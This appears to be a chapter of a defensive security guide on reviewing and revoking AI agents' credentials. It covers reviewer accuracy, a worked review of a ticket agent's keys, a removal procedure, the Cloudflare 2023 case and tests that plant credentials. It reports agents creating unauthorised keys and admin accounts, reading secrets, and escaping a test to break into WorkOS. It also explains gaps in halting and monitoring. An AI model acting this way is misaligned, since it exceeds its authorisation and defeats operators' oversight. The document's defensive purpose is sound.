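If the reviewer never answers, a setting determines what happens to the access. Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps* lists four choices: leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it or follow the recommendation. Operators should avoid automatic approval because it records approvals that nobody gave, and a later reviewer may rely on them.

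Microsoft says decisions take effect only when the review period ends, so if Whitlock denies access on the first day of a ten-day review, that access remains until the review is over. Entra removes denied access automatically only if an administrator has turned that setting on, and removal can fail, for example when the company manages a group on its own servers instead of in Entra. Someone should check afterwards that the access is gone.

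Some of the ticket agent's credentials, such as the courier's key, are outside Entra. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that reviews can now include data the operator uploads. The operator may still have to apply the results by hand. According to Microsoft (2025), Entra has kept only the last 12 months of review data since August 2025, so operators should export the results every year.

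### How long access lasts between reviews

If unauthorised access is equally likely to appear at any time, it exists on average for half the interval between checks before the next one. That is 45 days for a review every 90 days, and 12 hours for a daily automatic comparison with the access list.

These averages assume that the check never misses anything. If each review catches a share q of the access it should remove, and each review is an independent chance to catch it, the average becomes:

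average time to discovery = T × (1/q − ½)

If reviews are 90 days apart and the reviewer catches three-quarters of the problems, unauthorised access lasts 75 days on average. A ten-day review period adds another ten days before Entra removes the access.

Agent incidents have been much shorter than that. The first administrator accounts at OpenAI existed for about nine days, so a review every 90 days would have had a 10% chance of starting in that time. A daily comparison would have run about nine times. The account that an agent created there on 19 July lasted about eight hours, so a daily comparison would have had only a one-in-three chance of running before responders deleted it. Operators therefore need alerts on new credentials to catch access that an agent creates for itself, with the comparison as a backup.

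A full weekly review would cut the average wait to three and a half days if reviewers caught everything. But Whitlock would have to answer the same questions 52 times a year, which would increase the risk of approval fatigue.

Periodic reviews are better suited to access that builds up over months. A quarterly review could well have found the guest user at Salesloft, for example. Reviews also remove old keys before a stuck agent can find them.

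### How well reviewers decide

People who review access tend to approve it. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of an organisation in which reviewers removed only 1.2% of the access they reviewed. The researchers also asked ten specialists how much access in mid-sized and large organisations is excessive, and their average estimate was 23%.

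If both figures applied to one company, its reviewers would catch about 5% of excessive access each time. With a review every 90 days, the formula implies that excessive access would last about four and a half years on average before they removed it. This is only a rough illustration, since the specialists were estimating and weren't describing that organisation, but it suggests that improving reviewers' decisions would help far more than reviewing more often.

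Reviewers have an incentive to approve existing access. Removing access that an agent needs causes a stream of support tickets, and everyone knows who caused them, whereas approving access it doesn't need has no visible effect, and the reviewer shares responsibility with everyone who approved it before.

Baumer and colleagues also tested 102 students, mostly from business informatics and IT security, by having each review 160 grants of access in a fictitious marketing department. Half of the grants were excessive, and a short description of the department contained enough information to identify them. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per grant. The published averages imply that the average student removed about 61 of the 80 excessive grants and wrongly removed 9 of the 80 legitimate ones.

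Company reviewers probably do worse than the students, because they have more grants to check, poorer descriptions and colleagues who will complain, though the students had little reason to care about the result. Germany's research ministry supported the work, and two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the test.

For a third of the students, the software preselected "reject" for every grant. These students removed 77 grants on average, compared with 68 among students who saw no preselected answer, and they finished sooner. But they removed more of the legitimate grants, and their overall accuracy was no better.

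*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. The researchers compared a review screen they had designed with two commercial products, using 340 participants. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may not help much either. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a user who typed question marks into every box to get past the check. Very fast reviews are a more useful warning sign. The six students who finished in six minutes or less were much less accurate than the rest, so an operator could ask a second person to check any review finished implausibly fast.

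### Asking fewer questions

If a better screen mostly saves time, the operator should try to reduce the number of decisions. Suppose the company's agents hold 400 credentials and 388 of them match the access list exactly. A reviewer who sees only the other 12 can investigate each one properly. Entra has a preview report that finds users and agents whose access doesn't match what they received through the approved route.

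Showing only the differences is the best design for finding keys that agents have made. It doesn't reveal approved access that is no longer needed, so the operator also has to check when each credential was last used.

Reviewers need the date each credential or permission was last used. The ticket agent signs in all day, so a report on inactive identities would never include it, even if it held a key it hadn't used since the autumn. If the agent's role includes 40 permissions and the logs show it used only six in the last 90 days (invented figures), the reviewer should ask about the other 34. Hugging Face's connector had cluster administrator rights, which might have stood out in a report on unused permissions if the connector never used them.

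The date an agent last used its access can mislead reviewers. An agent may need some access only once a year, for the annual accounts, or it may use an unauthorised key every day, which makes the key look essential. Reviewers should treat disuse as a reason to remove access, but regular use doesn't justify keeping it.

An event can also trigger a review, without waiting for a fixed date. The end of a task is the best trigger, because the owner still remembers what the access was for. When a migration ends, the owner can remove the agent's migration rights the same day, whereas a quarterly review would leave them in place for another 45 days on average. This takes little work, but somebody has to record that the task has ended. A support desk's work never ends, so the ticket agent also needs a review when its owner changes jobs, when it gets a new tool, and when the operator switches it to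 a different model.

### Removing access by default

When a reviewer ignores an access review, the access usually stays in place. With removal by default, it ends unless a responsible person asks to keep it.

Microsoft offers this for agents through access packages, which are bundles of permissions with an approval process and an end date. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, the sponsor gets a notice before the access expires and can extend it or let it lapse. Permissions that an administrator assigns directly don't have this protection.

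Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that regular checks on whether agents were still needed were manual, and that it planned to automate more of them. Its documentation now describes a preview policy for inactive agents, according to Daily.Entra.News. The policy notifies an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Waiting a year between disabling and deleting an agent is a sensible precaution, because it gives an operator time to restore one that runs only once a year.

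Ninety days is still a long time for a forgotten agent to keep valid credentials. An operator could disable agents with powerful access after 30 days instead and accept a few more complaints.

Removal by default will sometimes stop useful work. If Whitlock is on holiday when the notice arrives, the support desk could lose its agent, so the notice should also go to her deputy. The operator should disable access before deleting it, because disabling is easy to reverse. With these precautions, removal by default is probably the best way to handle reviewers who don't respond, but it doesn't help with reviewers who approve everything.

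### Letting a model do the first pass

An AI model can read far more records than a manager will. Microsoft tried this with its Access Review Agent, which looked for open reviews once a day and recommended approving or denying each item. A fixed scoring method produced the recommendations from signals such as recent sign-ins, whether a person had left the company and earlier reviewers' decisions. A language model then explained each recommendation and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat.

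Microsoft scheduled the preview's removal for 27 March 2026 and said the agent would not go on general release. It cited customer feedback but didn't say what customers had disliked. Among other limits, the agent could handle at most 35 decisions per review and couldn't review directory roles, which include some of the most powerful access. Microsoft's documentation gives no accuracy figures, so the trial is weak evidence for or against such agents.

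Using earlier decisions as a signal is risky. If a tired reviewer approves a key in March, the key will look more legitimate in June, and a second careless approval will add to that appearance.

The student experiment gives some idea of how reviewers would respond to a model's advice. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the answers by whether the preselected choice had been right. Even when it was right, about 18% of the access that reviewers kept was excessive, compared with 24% when it was wrong.

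The safest use of a model is to choose which items people should review first and to recommend removals. A model shouldn't approve anything, because a wrong approval may stay hidden for years, while people usually notice a wrong removal quickly.

The operator also has to stop an agent from approving its own access. Microsoft's agent had its own identity, which could read reviews and save recommendations, but final decisions were made under the human reviewer's identity. Entra also offers self-reviews, in which employees say whether they still need their own access, but Microsoft's agent didn't support them. An operator shouldn't offer self-reviews to agents, because an agent stuck on a ticket can usually give a plausible reason for keeping a key.

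A decision recorded under a reviewer's identity may have been submitted by an agent acting on her behalf. The ticket agent makes refunds on Whitlock's behalf, and if it could also submit her reviews, its approval would look like hers. The review system should therefore reject any token that names an agent as the actor, and it should make Whitlock sign in again with multifactor authentication before she submits her decisions. It should also prevent agents from changing the access list, the choice of reviewer or the setting for unanswered reviews. If an agent could change that setting to "approve", it would keep its access whenever a review went unanswered.

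A model that does the first review may also read text written by the agent under review. If the ticket agent names a key "required for refunds, do not delete", the model may treat the key as necessary. The operator should give the model facts that the systems record themselves, such as who created the key and when, and leave out names and descriptions that an agent can edit.

### A review of ten credentials

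In this invented example, the company reviews the ticket agent on 8 March 2027, about 90 days after approving the agent's entry on the access list. The company hasn't yet set up a daily comparison. An administrator exports the credentials from each system, and Whitlock goes through them with the systems' owners.

| Credential | On the access list? | Last used | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
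| Certificate for the agent's identity | Yes | Today | Keep | Every run needs it, and renewal stops on 31 March |
| One-hour tokens for reading orders | Yes | Today | Keep | The scope matches the task |
| Ten-minute tokens for refunds | Yes | 3 March | Keep | Whitlock still approves each refund |
| Courier key ending 7Q4F | Yes | Today | Keep | The agent needs it to track parcels, and it expires on 31 March |
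| Refresh token for the ticket system | Yes, but with a narrower scope | Today | Replace | It covers all tickets, and the list allows only those about missing orders |
| Courier key ending 3KRA | No | 4 December | Delete | It was left over from a trial before launch |
| Orders database key ending W81C | No | 18 February | Disable immediately and investigate | The agent created it, and nobody approved it |
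| Password for the shared support mailbox | No | Today | Disable until someone approves a narrower credential | The agent uses it daily, but nobody authorised it |
| Key for editing customer addresses | Yes, since 11 January | 15 January | Delete | It was for a one-off correction that is finished |
| Key for the archive of old orders | Yes | 9 December | Disable now, delete after 30 days | The archive's owner didn't answer |

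The administrator should disable the orders database key as soon as she sees it, even if the review has another week to run. Removing the mailbox password will cause the most trouble, because the agent may be using it to read customers' replies. Whitlock should have someone answer those tickets by hand until the agent has a proper credential.

A daily comparison would have found the three unlisted credentials and the refresh token with the wrong scope, most of them long before March. It would not have flagged the address key or the archive key, because both were on the list.

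A rule that deleted everything unused for 30 days would have removed those two keys and the old courier key. But it would have kept the mailbox password, which the agent uses every day, and the key the agent made for itself, which was only 18 days old.

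## Removing unauthorised access and testing the controls

In the March review, the administrator disabled an orders database key that the ticket agent had made for itself 18 days earlier. Disabling the key may not end the access it gave. Suppose the agent used it on 18 February to schedule a nightly copy of all orders to a shared folder that anyone with the link can open. The database runs the copy under its own identity, so the copies will continue without the key. The administrator has to find everything that resulted from the key's use, and remove it in an order that doesn't let anyone put it back.

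### The removal procedure

1. Preserve the logs. Export the audit logs and transcripts and copy the agent's disk, because later steps destroy evidence and some log entries expire within a week. If this will take more than a few minutes, stop the agent first.
2. Stop the agent, along with any other run that uses its identity or can reach what it left behind. Otherwise agents may create new credentials while staff are deleting the old ones.
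3. Cut its issuing power. Block all its identities from creating credentials or granting access, because somebody else may have copies of its credentials and could use them to make replacements.
4. List everything its identities created, and everything those creations created. An item that staff delete too early may have been the only clue to the next one.
5. End live sessions. A session can outlast the key that started it, and can sometimes turn a disabled key back on.
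6. Revoke keys and consents. Include accounts, enrolled machines, sharing links and any credentials the agent found or copied.
7. Replace any signing key the agent could have read. Until then, anyone with a copy can forge tokens for identities that staff have just cleaned up.
8. Rebuild any system that staff can't be sure they have cleared, such as a machine on which the agent had root access.

The first three steps should take minutes. Disabling a key doesn't destroy its record, so the administrator was right to do that immediately.

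The fourth step usually takes longest. It is a search that repeats until it finds nothing new:

S₀ = the agent's identities and every credential it found

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ everything that members of Sₙ created, widened or copied

For the ticket agent, the first round adds the database key, the second adds the nightly copy and its folder, and the third adds the link. The search ends when a fourth round adds nothing. On its security blog, AWS describes an intrusion in which the intruder created an identity provider (a service that vouches for users), a role and an access key, then used the key to start a session. Deleting only the key would have left the rest in place.

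A model can speed up this search. Hugging Face used AI agents to work out from the log of the July attack which credentials the attackers had touched. This took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Operators should choose and test such a model before they need one.

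Replacing a signing key in an emergency is more disruptive than routine rotation because services must reject the old key at once, rather than accept it until its last tokens expire. Otherwise, forged tokens would keep working. Every program that relies on the key must then sign in again. This disruption is still better than leaving the key in use, as OpenAI did for six days in July.

A rebuild should start from a backup older than the agent's first unauthorised action, or it may restore an account that staff have just deleted. Staff also have to close the route the agent used, or it can get in again the same way.

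### Stopping a model doesn't revoke its credentials

OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, using the central system described in its *Control Room*. The company's November 2026 overview of safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes this halt.

Control Room stops a job by refusing its next request to the model. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, explains that the 35-second delay comes from a cache, which can briefly keep an old permission after staff have ordered a halt. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, it refuses all requests by default. This is a good design because an agent can't keep itself running by disabling Control Room.

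But this kind of halt stops only the model. A script the agent has already started can keep running, and a key it has created still works for anyone who has it, including another agent.

Even stopping a model can take longer than expected. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the July attack. It then found another version from that family still running and shut it down on 29 July. Operators are better protected against an overlooked copy if they also revoke the agent's credentials.

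### Cloudflare, 2023

In October 2023, an intruder obtained Cloudflare credentials by breaking into Okta, a company that provides sign-in services. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace all the stolen credentials but missed four out of thousands: one access token and three service accounts, which staff wrongly believed nobody used.

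The token and one service account together gave access to the server that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug reports. Another account gave access to the company's source code, and the last gave access to an isolated AWS environment with no sensitive data.

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November and reached the wiki the next day. It searched for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. On 16 November, it used the service account's administrator rights to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The new account would have preserved its access if Cloudflare had removed the service account. On 22 November, it also installed a remote-control program on the server.

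Cloudflare noticed the intruder on 23 November, which was Thanksgiving, after the intruder added the service account to an administrators' group at 15:58 UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 November, 16:00 | An automated alert reports the change to the group |
| 16:12 | Security staff start investigating |
| 16:35 | They disable the service account |
| 17:23 | They find and disable the user account the intruder created |
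| 17:43 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 21:31 | Staff block the intruder's known internet addresses |
| 24 November, 10:44 | The intruder's last known activity |
| 11:59 | Staff remove the remote-control program |

The intruder had prepared for staff to disable the stolen service account. When they did so, 35 minutes after the alert, the intruder's own account worked for another 48 minutes and the remote-control program stayed in place for almost 20 hours.

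The alert about the administrators' group worked very well, even on a public holiday. But the new user account had existed for a week by then, and Cloudflare doesn't report any alert from when it was created. A rule that compared new accounts with the list of employees would probably have caught it on 16 November.

In the clean-up, Cloudflare replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder. It reinstalled every machine in its global network. The intruder had tried and failed to reach a new data centre in São Paulo, so Cloudflare sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare still replaced the equipment. The urgent phase lasted until 5 January and took up much of the technical staff's time. CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare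 had missed.

If the Okta theft exposed 4,000 credentials (Cloudflare says only "thousands"), Cloudflare had replaced all but four of them, or 99.9%, by November. A clean-up therefore has to work through a complete list and confirm that each credential has stopped working. Cloudflare believed nobody used the last four, which was a good reason to revoke them first, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. If something does break, the operator learns who was using it.

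### A session that outlives its key

In AWS, a program can use a long-lived key to start a temporary session with its own credentials. AWS's *Account Manipulation* gives the session's length as 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12. The session lasts that long even if an administrator deletes the key.

Suppose an agent starts a 36-hour session at 11:45 on Monday and the administrator deletes its key at noon. The key no longer appears in any list, but the agent and anyone who has copied the session's credentials can still get in until 23:45 on Tuesday.

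CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* reports that human intruders have used this in real attacks. Responders often disabled a compromised user's keys but kept the user as evidence, which left the intruder's session running. If the user had permission to manage keys, the intruder could use that session to re-enable the disabled key. The removal procedure therefore has an early step that revokes the power to issue new credentials, and it ends sessions before dealing with keys.

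AWS checks a session's permissions at every request, so the way to stop an intruder's session is to attach a policy to the user that denies every action. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that the change may take a few minutes to work. Explicitly denying access is safer than removing the user's permissions because a file store's own policy might still let the session in without them, as with permissions boundaries. CrowdStrike recommends keeping the user and its old permissions so that investigators can see what the intruder could do.

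Denying all access to a role stops every agent that shares it. AWS recommends blocking one person's sessions using the identity recorded in them. This also works for agents if each has its own identity.

Google Cloud has a similar gap. Deleting a service account key doesn't revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it, according to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for the operation.

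A deleted key may also keep working for a while. In tests in May 2026, the security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys worked for up to 23 minutes, while service account keys stopped after about five seconds. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* adds that customers can't speed up the deletion or confirm when it is complete, although Google's deletion message says the key can no longer make requests. After deleting a Google API key, staff should watch the logs for at least half an hour.

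### Acting at once or watching first

Responders sometimes watch an intruder before acting, because if they disable one account too early, the intruder may delete evidence or switch to accounts the responders haven't found. Watching can reveal those accounts, but the intruder can do more damage in the meantime.

An operator dealing with its own agent should almost always act at once. It can stop the agent completely, which it can't do to a human intruder, and it can find much of what it would have learned by watching in the transcripts and logs. Delay is also risky because agents work fast. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets within three hours of the first alert.

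The choice is harder when the operator finds a key in use and doesn't know who is using it. Even then, the operator can deny the key all access and keep logging the refused requests to see where they come from and what was requested, though whoever is using the key may notice the refusals. Watching for longer makes sense only if the key gives access to nothing important, and there should be a time limit.

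Stopping an agent by mistake does fairly little harm. If the support desk handles its 500 tickets in an eight-hour day, an hour without the agent leaves about 60 tickets for staff. Whoever is on call should therefore have the authority to stop any agent and disable its identity without asking a manager. At Cloudflare, security staff disabled the service account more than an hour before the company declared an incident. If they had had to wait for the declaration, the intruder would have kept full administrator access for more than an hour longer.

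Restarting the agent should require more authority than stopping it. The agent's owner and the head of security should both have to agree, and only after staff have finished the removal procedure. Only the head of security should be able to decide to watch the agent rather than stop it, and that decision should be in writing.

OpenAI's new protocol will specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't respond. This would help at night and on weekends, when much of the activity at Hugging Face took place.

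### Planting harmless credentials

An operator can test the whole system by planting unauthorised credentials and seeing whether staff find and remove them. These credentials differ from the decoys described earlier, which are meant to be found by agents rather than by staff and their tools.

The ticket agent shouldn't be able to create a key, so the tester needs another identity to work under. The simplest choice is a test agent with its own entry on the access list, which rules out issuing credentials. The tester gives that identity permission to create credentials in a few places and then uses it to plant different kinds:

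| Planted item | Control that should find it |
| --- | --- |
| An API key that nobody approved | Log alert |
| A second secret on a test app | Log alert |
| A temporary session started from a planted key | Log alert, then the removal procedure |
| A guest user with no permissions | Log alert or daily comparison |
| A permission wider than the access list allows | Daily comparison |
| An extra administrator on a test machine | Daily comparison, if it covers machine settings |
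| Approved access for a task that has ended | Access review |

Each item should look ordinary but give access only to something worthless, such as an empty database with a plausible name. Each also needs an expiry date wherever the system allows one, because this kind of test could easily leave access behind. Microsoft and Klue both suffered intrusions through access left over from testing.

The tester should also try to create a key as the real ticket agent. The system should refuse the attempt and still raise an alert. If the attempt succeeds, a block is missing, and the operator should treat the key as a real incident.

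Very few people should know about the test. The head of security has to approve it, and one person who is always reachable should be able to call it off, for example if responders are about to take the orders database offline. The same person keeps the list of planted items where no agent can read it. On-call staff, reviewers and the agents' owners should know that such tests happen, but not when. If the tester plants anything in another company's system, such as the courier's, that company has to agree first.

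Three measurements matter most:

- share found = items found ÷ items planted
- dwell time = time of discovery − time of creation
- time to full revocation = last time the credential worked − time of discovery

To measure the last one, the tester keeps trying the credential, and any session started from it, until every attempt fails. Aikido found that how long a deleted Google key keeps working depends on the server's location, so the tester should try from more than one region and continue for half an hour after the first refusal. An item that still works after staff have marked it as revoked counts as a failure.

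Missed items can make dwell times look better than they are. Suppose staff find 50 of 60 items within ten minutes and never find the other ten. The average for the 50 looks excellent because it leaves out the ten worst results. The operator should report the share of all items, including missed ones, found within an hour, a day and 90 days.

### What a perfect score means

Suppose the operator plants 60 credentials and staff find them all. The true miss rate could still be about 5%. If each item has the same independent chance p of being missed, the chance of finding all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

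(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 items, p is 4.9%, so a system that missed one credential in 20 would still get a perfect score in about 5% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same value of p and is easier to remember.

| Items planted, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If staff miss three of the 60, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

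Whether a 5% miss rate is good enough depends on how many credentials agents create. The ticket agent in the earlier example made about 18 unauthorised keys a year, so the company would miss about one a year. That may be acceptable if the key expires after a day, but not if it never expires.

The calculation also assumes that the planted items are a fair sample. Planting 60 keys in the same system is close to repeating one test 60 times, and finding them all provides no evidence about other systems. Planting ten in each of six systems provides some evidence about all six, but finding all ten in one system is still consistent with a miss rate of 26% there. The operator should plant more keys in the systems where a missed key would do the most harm.

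Planting all 60 in one week would also spoil the test, because staff would soon realise what was happening. Five a month for a year is more realistic. At ten minutes per alert, responders would spend about ten hours on them over the year. Even with the tester's own work added, that is little effort compared with Cloudflare's clean-up.

### Agents that adapt

Even a well-designed test may overstate how well the controls work against a real agent. Unlike a planted key, an agent can change its approach when something blocks it. The tester also plants the kinds of access that people have already thought of, and the controls were probably designed for those same kinds. The 4.9% limit therefore applies to credentials like the planted ones and could be far too low for others.

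Operators can reduce this problem by having somebody who didn't build the controls choose what to plant, and by adding new kinds of access to the tests after each published incident. OpenAI is developing automated tools that regularly test its controls, and it plans to have its own models do more of this work. These models may well find gaps that a person would miss, but they need strict limits, since the agent that broke into WorkOS in October had escaped from a test of its hacking skill. Any credentials the models create during a test should go through the same removal procedure afterwards.
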